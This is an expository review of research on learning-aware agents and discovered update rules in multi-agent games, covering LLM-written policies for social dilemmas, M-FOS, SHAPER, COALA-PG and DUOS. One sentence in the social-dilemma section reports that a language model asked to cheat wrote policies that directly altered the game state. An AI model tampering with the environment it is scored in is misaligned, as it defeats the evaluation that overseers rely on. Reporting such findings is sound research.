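The same approach can produce complete reinforcement learning algorithms. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved update rules for single agents and banned several standard mechanisms, including learning from the agent's own estimates of future reward. Each candidate needed 25 training runs, five on each of five tasks, and one generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs. Searches with GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The best rules learn a model of the environment and use it to look a few steps ahead. One of these rules also trains the policy to imitate the resulting plans. After further tuning, this rule scored 248 on a swimming task, where PPO scored 95, but only 1,604 on a walking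 task, where the hand-designed algorithm SAC scored 4,595. Learning was often unstable, and agents did not always maintain their performance. The fitness function did not penalise this because it counted only the best policy found during training. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are new combinations of existing mechanisms, much like the useful parts of VAD-CFR.

### Writing policies for social dilemmas

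The searches described so far rewarded low exploitability or high individual return. Víctor Gallego applied language models to sequential social dilemmas, which extend the prisoner's dilemma to grid worlds where agents act over many steps. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 point for each apple, but apples regrow only if the river is clean enough. An agent loses 1 point for each cleaning shot, while everyone benefits from the cleaner river, so a selfish agent would leave the cleaning to others. In Gathering, apples regrow on a timer, and agents can share them or use a beam to remove rivals temporarily.

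In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Gallego (2026) searched for policies rather than learning algorithms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python policy, ten agents each ran it, and the model revised it three times based on the results. The model was told to maximise the reward per agent. In some runs it received only the average reward as feedback, and in others it also received measures of the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peacefulness.

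The instruction rewards cooperation, even though it sounds selfish. Ten agents run the same program, and their average reward is a tenth of the group's total. The program therefore gains nothing when one of its agents takes an apple from another, and it loses reward when no agent cleans the river.

The extra measures helped most in Cleanup. Gemini's programs earned the group 2.75 points per step with them and 1.79 without, while Claude's earned 1.37 and 1.14. There were only three runs of each kind, and Gemini's ranges overlapped. The way the programs assigned cleaners may explain the difference. One program written with the extra measures used more cleaners as pollution rose, up to seven of the ten agents, while one written without them only ever let four particular agents clean.

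In Gathering, the extra measures hardly affected the total reward. But one program written from reward alone included routines for chasing and shooting rivals, which only waste time when every rival is a copy of the same program. When Gallego explicitly asked a model to cheat, it wrote policies that directly altered the state of the game.

### Choosing between total reward and the worst-off agent

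*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) put an outer loop around this process. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the system that produces the policies, including the prompt, the feedback, the library of helper functions and the number of revisions. It kept a change if the resulting policy scored better on separate random seeds and otherwise undid it. It could not edit the games or the scoring.

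Fitness was either the group's total reward per step or the return of the worst-off agent over 1,000 steps. The table gives average results for Cleanup. An equality of 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Policy writer | Fitness | Group reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | None (hand-designed system) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
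| Gemini | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet | None (hand-designed system) | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

Searching for higher total reward greatly increased the group's reward but left the worst-off agent with less than before. The resulting systems assigned some agents to clean permanently, and their work produced apples that others ate. When the searches instead optimized the worst-off agent's return, all four added an explicit fairness mechanism. None of the four searches for total reward did so, although the coding agent's standing instructions were the same in both cases and did not mention such mechanisms.

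Three of the four fair systems rotated the cleaning. With ten agents numbered from 0 to 9, for example, agent $i$ can clean at step $t$ whenever

$$\big(i + \lfloor t/50 \rfloor\big) \bmod 10 < 3.$$

Three agents are then cleaning at any time, and the duty rotates every 50 steps, so each agent spends 30% of its time cleaning. In the remaining system, all agents switch together between cleaning and harvesting, depending on how dirty the river is.

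Optimizing for fairness reduced total reward by only about 1% with Gemini, because agents that rotate roles keep the river as clean as agents with fixed roles. The reduction was about 18% with Claude Sonnet, which Gallego attributes to the model's greater difficulty in writing complex coordination code. Gathering needed no separate fairness objective, because its agents all face the same situation and searches that optimized total reward already reached an average equality of at least 0.96.

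These results come from two runs per condition, with a single model as the coding agent. They also involve a narrower kind of cooperation than the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because one program assigns work to every agent. An individual agent in Cleanup could often earn more by skipping its cleaning shift and picking apples while the others kept the river clean. The search never tests this, so Gallego describes the outcome as joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among self-interested players. Testing whether code evolution favours exploitation would require an outer loop that scores programs separately as they play against different programs. Gallego leaves games between agents with different code to future work.

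## Meta-learned agents that exploit or cooperate with learning opponents

Gallego's searches scored all the agents as a group. The outer loop of Lu and colleagues' Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) instead scores a single agent on its own return while its opponent also learns. The resulting agents exploited naive learners but cooperated with other M-FOS agents.

### The meta-game

M-FOS treats a whole lifetime as one long game, the meta-game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it has these parts:

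- The state consists of both players' policies in the last episode, ten probabilities in all.
- The action is the agent's own policy for the next episode, five probabilities.
- The reward is the agent's return in that episode.
- A lifetime, which Lu and colleagues call a meta-episode, lasts 100 episodes, and the opponent updates after each one.

A small neural network, the meta-policy, takes the state as input and outputs the action. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights to raise the sum of the 100 rewards. The opponent's learning affects the meta-policy only through how the state changes between episodes.

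The meta-policy turns an old policy into a new one, much as an update rule does, but it can't be reused in another game. In these small games the network never receives a payoff as input, so everything it has learned about the game is in its weights. If it were trained on the prisoner's dilemma and then put into chicken, its input wouldn't show that the game had changed. Lee and colleagues note that such shapers need retraining for each game. M-FOS also takes the opponent's exact policy as input, which few real opponents would reveal.

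In the Coin Game, a policy is a whole neural network, which is too large for the meta-policy to take as input or produce as output. Instead, the meta-policy takes the record of the last episodes and outputs a short vector, which a second network uses as an extra input while it plays. A lifetime is 16 episodes of 16 steps each.

### Below mutual defection

Lu and colleagues scored each round of mutual cooperation as −1 and mutual defection as −2. M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round over a lifetime against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same kind of learner, which averaged −1.52. The two players' scores differ only in rounds where one defects alone, by 3 points each time. M-FOS's lead of 1.63 therefore means that it defected alone in more than half of all rounds, weighted by the discount factor. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new random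 seeds and got almost the same result, about −0.48 for M-FOS and −2.17 for the learner.

The naive learner could have secured −2 by always defecting. Extortion cannot push a player below that level if the player finds its best reply, so M-FOS must be doing more than extorting. It starts by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often. Then it switches back and forth between an extortion-like policy, which rewards cooperation, and plain defection. When M-FOS defects, the learner's gradient points towards defection too, but one update isn't enough to make it defect fully. The learner goes on cooperating for a while and earns close to the lone cooperator's −3 in those rounds. M-FOS returns to the extortion-like policy before the learner stops cooperating.

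Lu and colleagues also tried an opponent without this lag, which saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson. Because the opponent adapted to the policy it saw, M-FOS could choose one whose best reply favoured M-FOS. If the opponent cooperated in every round, a score of −0.71 for M-FOS would leave the opponent with about −1.58, which corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3. The most that M-FOS could earn against a perfect replier is −0.5, because if it earned more, the opponent would do better by always defecting.

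In matching pennies, M-FOS won an average of 0.20 per round against the naive learner by making the learner's policy cycle and anticipating its next change. LOLA won only 0.02 because it drifted towards the equilibrium, where neither player wins anything on average.

### Chicken and the Coin Game

In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, each player loses 100 points in a crash. M-FOS earned 0.97 against a naive learner, almost the maximum of 1, and the learner earned −1.03.

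LOLA, however, exploited M-FOS, scoring 0.87 to M-FOS's −0.94. From most random starting policies, LOLA drives straight with high probability after a single update. M-FOS also starts from a random policy, so by its first real choice it can only swerve or risk a crash. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, it earned 0.5 and LOLA −1.5, so in both versions the player that committed first exploited the other. The two players' payoffs sum to zero unless they crash, so the total of −1 in the second version implies a crash in about one round in 200. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 because neither gave way.

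In the Coin Game, M-FOS earned 44.26 over a lifetime against a naive learner trained with PPO, which earned −24.62. The learner picked up more and more coins of its own colour, and M-FOS benefited from this cooperation. Two M-FOS agents earned 20.56 each after the self-play training described below, and two PPO learners earned 4.25 each. M-FOS therefore earned the most by exploiting the PPO learner, but that pair's total was less than half that of two M-FOS agents.

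### The same fitness with two outer searches

Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with two outer searches, PPO and a genetic algorithm. Their main tables give the better result, and an appendix lists both. The third opponent in the table below, M-MAML, starts from a meta-learned policy close to tit-for-tat and then learns naively. Each cell gives M-FOS's score first.

| Opponent in the prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
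|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.75 / −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84 / −1.52 | −0.67 / −1.86 |

M-FOS cooperated with LOLA when trained with PPO and exploited it when trained with a genetic algorithm. Both searches maximised M-FOS's own return, and exploitation scored higher. The cooperation therefore arose because PPO missed the better strategy, and is not evidence that the fitness function favours cooperation.

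Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but step size may matter. PPO changes the policy in small steps, and a small step away from mutual cooperation may only provoke LOLA to retaliate. The genetic algorithm tried 2,048 candidates with large random changes to their weights, so it could reach a quite different strategy directly. The two searches also used different amounts of data for each candidate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

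The genetic algorithm did not always produce the more exploitative agent, since the agent trained with PPO took more from the naive learner. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), evolution strategies, which search without derivatives, found an outcome that was better for both players than the one reinforcement learning found. In that paper's version of the Coin Game, M-FOS trained by reinforcement learning earned 0.94 an episode and its naive opponent −0.23, while M-FOS trained with evolution strategies earned 3.13 and its opponent 2.27. One trained agent is therefore weak evidence about what a fitness function selects for, unless a second kind of search produces a similar agent.

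### From naive learners to copies

When two M-FOS agents train against each other, each treats the other's meta-learning as part of its environment, just as naive learners do with each other's learning. Training is then unstable and depends heavily on how the agents are initialized. Lu and colleagues therefore introduced M-FOS opponents gradually. An agent trains against a naive learner with probability $\lambda$ and against another M-FOS agent otherwise, and $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0 over training.

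Lu and colleagues describe the schedule only in general terms, but Lee and colleagues give the numbers from their code. In the prisoner's dilemma, $\lambda$ falls by 0.0015 per update, so self-play makes up half of the training after about 333 of the 1,024 updates and all of it after 667. In the Coin Game, training stops using naive learners after 200 of 1,000 updates.

The tracing procedure, a method from game theory for choosing among many equilibria, inspired M-FOS's order of training, first against naive learners and then against each other. In the tracing procedure, all players start with the same expectation of how the others will behave and then adjust to one another step by step. In M-FOS, the shared expectation is that everyone else is a naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues later explained why this order works by showing that policies that extort naive learners become cooperative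 when they train against each other.

With the schedule, two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, and most of their final policies resembled tit-for-tat. The method assumes that one designer controls the training of both agents, that both go through the same course, and that $\lambda$ falls slowly enough for each agent to stay close to its best play throughout. An agent from another developer may meet none of these conditions. The result depends on the schedule as well as the fitness function, so it doesn't show that maximising one's own return is enough to produce cooperation.

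Lee and colleagues also got near-perfect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, at 2.99 out of 3 on their scale. The Coin Game result was less reliable. Three runs of the original code scored 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42, and only the last reached Lee and colleagues' pass mark of 15.4. Three runs of another implementation, in a slightly different version of the game, scored 29.95, 25.98 and −3.48.

### SHAPER and the role of memory

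Khan and colleagues argue that M-FOS doesn't need two networks. Their method, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network that plays the game directly and, as in RL², keeps its memory between episodes. Evolution strategies adjust the weights at the end of each lifetime. In the matrix games, SHAPER has 1,104 weights, compared with 5,360 for M-FOS.

The memory holds two kinds of information, which Khan and colleagues call "history" and "context". History is what has happened in the current episode, which an agent needs to reward or punish the last move. Context is what happened in earlier episodes, which reveals how the opponent is learning. For comparison, they included the Good Shepherd, a 2022 method that keeps one fixed policy for the whole lifetime and sees at most the previous round.

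In matching pennies, SHAPER won 0.9 per round against naive learners, M-FOS won 0.8, and the Good Shepherd won nothing. An opponent can learn the best reply to a fixed policy, so the only safe fixed policy is to play at random. An agent with memory can wait until the opponent has adapted and then change its play.

Khan and colleagues then wiped SHAPER's memory between episodes. With episodes of only two rounds, its winnings in matching pennies fell from 0.5 to zero. With 100 rounds they didn't fall, because SHAPER could work out the opponent's current policy within a single episode. In a prisoner's dilemma test, the opponent stopped learning without warning after two episodes. SHAPER defected against opponents that had frozen as defectors and exploited those that had frozen as cooperators, and earned an average of −0.8. A version without context earned −1.25 because it did not change its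 strategy when the opponent stopped learning.

Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned −0.1 a round and its opponent −2.8. By the same arithmetic as before, SHAPER defected while the opponent cooperated in at least 90% of rounds. Khan and colleagues call its policies extortion-like, but in true extortion the victim's best reply is to cooperate, whereas here the victim would have gained 0.8 a round by always defecting. SHAPER's result therefore depends even more than M-FOS's on the opponent being slow to find its best reply.

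The result also depends on the length of the lifetime. Khan and colleagues used 100 episodes of 100 rounds, while Lee and colleagues used 50 episodes of 20 rounds. A SHAPER agent trained in the long format earned 3.63 per round in that format but only 2.67 in the short one, where mutual cooperation earns 3 in both. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a short lifetime leaves less time to profit from an opponent once it cooperates. Retraining in the short format raised the average to 2.97, slightly below the 3.15 that Lee and colleagues required, though one of three runs reached 3.15. SHAPER passed easily in matching pennies.

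### Opponents that cannot learn

Khan and colleagues noticed a problem with the Coin Game. Late in meta-training, each new opponent is a beginner, while the agent has played many times and can pick up every coin before the opponent reaches it. The opponent then gets no reward from anything it does and has nothing to learn from, but the agent's score still looks as if it had successfully shaped the opponent's learning.

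The scores alone can't rule this out. If one player takes all the coins, the other loses 2 points for half of them, so the two totals are equal and opposite. When Lee and colleagues reran the original M-FOS code, M-FOS averaged 70.89 and its naive opponent −75.00. That is close to this pattern, though other ways of playing could produce similar scores. In Lu and colleagues' own runs, the opponents did learn something, since they came to prefer their own coins.

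Khan and colleagues fixed the problem by showing each player the board centred on that player. Beginners then learned to collect about as many coins as their skilled opponents. Khan and colleagues also recommend checking that a beginner can learn against an ordinary trained agent before crediting a method with shaping.

Even after this change, the Coin Game is a poor test of whether an agent can track an opponent's learning, because an agent can often tell from the board what has just happened. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for example, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin. The Good Shepherd has almost no memory, yet it earned 5.44 per episode to its opponent's −4.17, much like SHAPER's 4.63 to −3.35.

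### When shaping helps both players

Leaving nothing for the opponent stops working if the agent needs the opponent to be competent. Khan and colleagues built a game with this requirement on an 8×8 grid. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then meet to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The mix of coins sets each player's probability of cooperating. Neither player earns anything until both have collected a coin.

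Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode. Against a naive learner, SHAPER earned 22.44 and its opponent 21.49, while M-FOS, also trained with evolution strategies, earned 15.49 and its opponent 23.88. Early in a lifetime, SHAPER picked up most of the defect coins, so the opponent found mainly cooperate coins, earned some reward with them and learned to look for more. The outer loop rewarded the agent's own return, as in the simple prisoner's dilemma, but here the agent earned more by making the opponent better off.

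Khan and colleagues also had the trained shapers play one another in this game. Two SHAPER agents scored 16.48 each, and two M-FOS agents scored about the same. When SHAPER played M-FOS, they scored only 7.32 and 5.08, little better than a pair of naive learners. Two Good Shepherds scored zero. These agents had trained only against naive learners, so how they played against other shapers was largely accidental. Lee and colleagues suspect the same cause for the very low scores of SHAPER and M-FOS when each played its own copy in chicken.

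### Learning from batches

Meulemans and colleagues argue that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode, which obscures the reward from shaping the opponent. Real opponents usually update on a batch of games played in parallel. If the agent defects once in one of 100 such games, the immediate gain appears only in that game. The effect on the opponent's update is about a hundredth of what it would be with a single game, but the updated policy then plays in all 100 games, so the total effect on later rewards is just as large. An outer loop has to add up these small effects across the batch.

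The same recurrent network was trained with the M-FOS rule and with a corrected version of that rule. Against naive learners, the network trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less reward than the one trained with the corrected rule, which first encouraged cooperation and later exploited it. In a mixed group of naive learners and shapers, shapers trained with the M-FOS rule ended in mutual defection, while those trained with the corrected rule cooperated with each other.

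This doesn't contradict the earlier results in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues calculated returns exactly from policies of five numbers, so they had no batch of sampled games to weigh wrongly. But it means the cooperation they found may not carry over to larger networks that learn from samples. Here, too, the way of estimating the gradient changed the behaviour, although the fitness was the same.

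### Costs, and a test with language models

The meta-game grows quickly with the size of the inner game. If each of five probabilities could take only ten values, a player would have 100,000 possible policies, and the meta-game would have ten billion states. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified M-FOS that uses such a grid and proved an upper bound on the number of samples it needs to come close to the best strategy. The bound grows exponentially with the number of players and with the number of states and actions in the inner game. Their experiments in matching pennies also showed exponential growth. A neural network can generalise between similar policies, so M-FOS needs far fewer samples than the bound suggests, about 4 million lifetimes for the prisoner's dilemma in Lee and colleagues' settings. The analysis covers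 only naive opponents, not self-play.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the approach to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2, with about 2 billion parameters each, played the matrix games by outputting one letter per round. The naive copy received the rules and the last round as input and updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which served as its context, and updated only after five episodes.

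Two naive copies settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper exploited its opponent in that game, in matching pennies and in chicken. In the stag hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, it led both players to better results. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper only with the opponent it had trained with, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could shape a learner it hadn't trained with.

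## How the mix of training partners changes extortion into cooperation

M-FOS agents exploit naive learners but, after a gradual switch to training with copies, cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the exploitation leads to the cooperation. They call an agent learning-aware if its training takes account of how its partner learns, and their argument has three steps:

1. Training against naive learners favours extortion, because a naive learner cooperates more when cooperation earns it more.
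2. Extortion makes cooperation the other side's best reply, so a partner that is still learning moves towards cooperation.
3. If two extortioners keep learning against each other, each therefore moves the other towards cooperation.

### Two extortioners in numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator earns −1. Each payoff is 2 higher than in Lu and colleagues' version. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

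An extortioner might cooperate with probability 0.8 after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. The partner loses 1 each time it cooperates, but raises its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by 80 percentage points, which is worth 1.6 if we ignore discounting. The partner's best reply is therefore to always cooperate. It then earns an average of 0.6 a round and the extortioner earns 1.2, so the extortion factor is 2.

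When two of these extortioners meet, cooperation soon breaks down and neither restarts it, so both end up earning 0. But each now faces a partner against which cooperating gives up 1 and gains 1.6, so if both follow their own payoff gradients, they begin to cooperate more.

This gives only the direction of the first steps. The same gradient also makes each player more forgiving of defection, and a player that forgives too readily gives its partner a reason to defect again, so experiments are needed to determine whether the pair ends up cooperating.

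### Experiments with exact gradients

Meulemans and colleagues first used policies defined by five numbers, for which they could calculate returns and gradients exactly. The learning-aware agent maximised its total return over the learner's successive updates when it played a naive learner. It followed the ordinary gradient of a single game when it played another learning-aware agent, because both agents keep the same policy for a whole lifetime. Learning-aware agents are therefore naive towards each other, so extortion works on them.

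Training against naive learners alone produced extortion. Press and Dyson's formula for extortionate strategies fitted the 64 trained policies well but did not fit random policies. When two trained extortioners then learned against each other, they became cooperative, although this second phase included no naive learners.

Agents that trained with both kinds of partner also learned to cooperate with each other, while agents that met only other learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In the second group, no agent sees its partner learn during a lifetime, so an agent that always defects gets no sign that rewarding cooperation would change its partner's behaviour.

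Naive learners give an agent that always defects a reason to start cooperating. After the first round, such an agent meets only two situations: its partner has just cooperated, or both have defected. Cooperating after mutual defection would teach a naive learner to defect, while cooperating after the learner has cooperated teaches it to cooperate. Only the second response brings the agent more reward, so the agent learns that one first. Mixed groups escaped mutual defection this way in eight runs that began with about a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation. The agents soon learned to shape naive learners, but they took longer to cooperate with each other because shaping gave them no reason to cooperate in the first round.

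Tit-for-tat was not stable in the mixed group either. Agents that started with it moved to a slightly different policy that shaped naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

### Why LOLA agents cooperate

This account can also explain why LOLA learners cooperate even without any naive learners in the group. LOLA's update simulates a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy. If the simulation runs for only a few steps, this learner stays close to the real opponent, so the gradient reflects both a learner that the agent can shape and an opponent that is trying to shape the agent.

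Meulemans and colleagues tested this by making LOLA learners look further ahead. Pairs of learners cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but earned little when they looked 20 steps ahead. The long-sighted learners did badly because each was trying to extort the other. They had not simply learned to defect, since one of their policies, held fixed, extorted a new naive learner into cooperating.

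Adding the ordinary gradient against the actual opponent raised the agents' rewards again. Meulemans and colleagues kept LOLA's own gradient at full weight for one or two steps, but reduced it to 75% at three steps, 60% at ten and 40% at twenty. This is good evidence for the argument, because adding the ordinary gradient changes the balance between the two pressures without changing the game. It also shows that the right balance depends on how the agents learn.

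### The COALA-PG gradient

Exact gradients require the partner's parameters and learning rule. COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), the corrected version of the M-FOS rule, works from sampled play instead. The naive learner updates its policy after each batch of $B$ parallel games. The learning-aware agent's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l} \nabla \log \pi(a_l^b \mid h_l^b)\,\Big(\frac{1}{B}\,G_l^{b} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B} F_l^{b'}\Big)\Big],$$

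where $a_l^b$ is the agent's action at step $l$ of game $b$, and $h_l^b$ is everything it has observed in that game and the earlier ones in the same sequence. $G_l^b$ is the reward still to come in the current episode of game $b$, and $F_l^{b'}$ is the reward from all later episodes in game $b'$. The later rewards come from every game because the learner's update carries the action's effect into all of them. The M-FOS rule overweights the current episode because it leaves out the first $1/B$, which amounts to a factor of 16 with the 16 parallel games used in the prisoner's dilemma.

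COALA-PG differentiates only the agent's own action probabilities, whereas LOLA also needs the mixed derivative through the opponent's update. COALA-PG treats that update as part of the environment, so its effect appears in later rewards. The disadvantage is that the agent has to detect this effect in noisy rewards. Meulemans and colleagues note that differentiating through the update can give more detailed information when the model of the partner is accurate, but can do harm when it is inaccurate.

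### Pools of neural networks

Meulemans and colleagues trained a pool of four learning-aware agents and ten naive ones on the sampled prisoner's dilemma. A learning-aware agent played a naive agent in 75% of its games and another learning-aware agent in the rest. Each lifetime lasted 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Both kinds of agent had the same recurrent architecture, but the naive agents' memory covered only the current episode. The learning-aware agents had to work out from play which kind of partner they faced.

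Agents trained with COALA-PG in a pool that included naive learners cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. Without naive learners, they failed to cooperate. COALA-PG agents also led M-FOS agents to cooperate when the two trained together alongside naive learners. The COALA-PG agents averaged 0.850 and the M-FOS agents 0.853, close to the score of 1 for full cooperation.

The second game was CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 5×4 grid. The probability that a new apple appears at each step falls from 1 when the river is clean to 0 when three cells are dirty. The game starts with three dirty cells, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the target for five steps.

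The mixed pool contained three learning-aware and three naive agents, and 75% of games were again against naive learners. Lifetimes lasted five episodes of 64 steps. Complete beginners would have learned too slowly, so the naive learners started as copies of the current learning-aware agents. When playing with each other, COALA-PG agents earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by the M-FOS rule.

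In a separate experiment with only naive partners, COALA-PG agents left more of the cleaning to the learners, but these learners still earned more than those paired with agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and both players zapped less. The exploited learners therefore gained from being shaped, though less than they would have from an equal division of the work.

### Learning within an episode

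These experiments divide the agents into naive learners, which update often, and learning-aware agents, which update only after a whole lifetime. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division. Its agents play single episodes of 100 rounds and update their weights between episodes by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies, each defined by five randomly drawn probabilities.

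An agent that meets many different opponents benefits from identifying each one during play and switching to a good response. Like RL² agents, it does this through its memory, a process called in-context learning. The agent therefore behaves like a naive learner within an episode, so a partner can extort it. Over many episodes, it can also learn to extort others through its own weight updates.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the next observation, action and reward. To choose a move, it simulates 15 rounds ahead with this network and favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards. Before play begins, the network learns from 200,000 games between random policies.

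Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other in the mixed pool. Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead:

- In one test, the agents received the opponent's five probabilities at the start, or a signal that the opponent was another learning agent. They no longer had to infer who they were playing, so they had less reason to adapt during the game.
- In the other, the agents met only one other learning agent and no random policies. PPI's initial training also used random moves instead of games between random policies.

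Weis and colleagues then tested the steps separately. They first trained an agent only against random policies, and it learned to find the best reply to an unfamiliar policy within an episode. Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent took the larger share of the reward, earning about 0.9 with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

The PPI agent earned less than the A2C agent but fits the argument better, because its behaviour resembled regular extortion. The A2C agent behaved irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect it used a complex strategy to exploit weaknesses of that particular opponent. The argument requires cooperation to be the opponent's best reply, which such a strategy does not guarantee.

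Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two of the extortionate agents against each other. The PPI pairs became more cooperative, both within each episode and over training. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later returned to mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. A2C agents reached cooperation in the full pool, so continued practice against random policies may help to maintain it.

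The same pattern appeared in the mixed pool before training had finished. Learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and then cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against random policies that did not reciprocate.

### What the argument depends on

The experiments do not show how many naive learners a pool needs. Meulemans and colleagues compared pools with no naive learners to pools in which networks played 75% of their games against them, and Weis and colleagues used an even split with random policies. If agents meet too few exploitable partners, they may never escape mutual defection, while agents that meet only exploitable partners have no reason to stop extorting. Lee and colleagues tested agents trained only against naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma tournament where mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round and mutual defection earns 1.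 These agents, M-FOS, SHAPER and a reconstruction of COALA-PG, earned between 1.18 and 1.42 against one another. Lee and colleagues trained their own update rule on a mixture that included 40% self-play and 40% naive learners.

Extortion also depends on the kind of naive learner. The COALA-PG reconstruction had trained with networks that learned from sampled games, but in the same tournament it played a naive learner that followed exact gradients. It earned 2.02 a round and the learner earned 1.93, so its skill at extortion largely failed to transfer.

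The starting policies seem less important, at least for policies of five numbers trained with exact gradients, since mixed groups reached cooperation from near-certain defection and kept it when they started from tit-for-tat. Larger networks may behave differently. Weis and colleagues use a game that always ends after 100 rounds, and they say their small networks behave roughly as if it were endless. A more capable network could learn to defect in the last round, which would weaken its partner's incentive to cooperate in the round before.

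All these games have two players, even when the agents come from a larger pool, so an agent can direct its rewards and punishments at the partner whose behaviour it wants to change. In the full Cleanup game, an agent that stops cleaning punishes everyone, including those who cooperated. Other forms of shaping can handle larger groups. For example, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which encourages an agent to take actions that benefit others when its own earlier actions have turned out well. Because this method shapes agents differently, its success would not show that mutual extortion leads to cooperation in a group.

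The argument also depends on both sides having similar power to shape each other. In the example with an extortion factor of 2, if one player stops learning while the other continues, the one still learning comes to cooperate and earns 0.6, half as much as the other. In the experiment of Weis and colleagues, the frozen agent was the one at a disadvantage, because it kept adapting within each episode but could not learn to resist a partner that was learning to extort it. Meulemans and colleagues likewise expect COALA-PG agents to extort LOLA learners, whose entire learning process fits into one COALA-PG lifetime. Their agents had equal payoffs and, in most experiments, the same training method, so the results provide little evidence about agents that differ in speed, information or what they stand to lose.

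The most direct challenge comes from Lee and colleagues, who tried to reproduce COALA-PG without released code. Their reconstruction easily passed the test against naive learners, scoring 1.376 and 1.401 against a pass mark of 0.40. It did not reproduce cooperation in the mixed pool, scoring 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5. Another attempt with the original number of optimiser steps also failed.

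The failure may come from an error in the reconstruction, and it does not affect the experiments with exact gradients, which are much simpler to repeat. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation from networks in a mixed pool, but they used a different method, and their team included Meulemans and two of his earlier co-authors. The extortion of naive learners therefore has independent support, but the cooperation of COALA-PG networks in mixed pools does not yet.

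## An update rule discovered by playing general-sum games

M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG store what they learn about shaping in a network that needs retraining for each new game. Lee and colleagues instead looked for an explicit update rule, separate from the policy it trains, as DiscoRL had done for single agents. They call the result Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS). An agent that uses the finished rule needs only its own payoffs and record of play, and never receives the opponent's policy, parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

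As far as its developers know, DUOS is the first update rule discovered for an agent in general-sum games. One near precedent, COLA, fitted a network that represents both players' updates to an equation derived from LOLA. Another, *Meta-Value Learning* (2023), learned a value for each pair of policies and used its gradient as the update. On the payoff scale of Lu and colleagues, it averaged −0.55 against a naive learner, which earned −2.00, so it exploited its opponent about as well as M-FOS did. But it needs both players' parameters and has to be fitted to each game. The claim that DUOS is first holds for rules that work from the agent's own experience.

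### From one match to the next policy

After each 20-round match of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule receives nine numbers for each of the five states in which the policy sets a probability of cooperating. Five of them only mark which state it is. The others are

- the share of the match's rounds played in that state
- how often the opponent cooperated there
- the agent's own probability of cooperating there
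- the agent's average reward there, divided by the largest payoff.

Suppose six of the 20 rounds followed mutual cooperation and the opponent cooperated in four of those six. The rule then receives a share of $6/20 = 0.3$ and an opponent cooperation frequency of $(4+1)/(6+2) = 0.625$. The added counts pull the estimate towards one half when there is little evidence.

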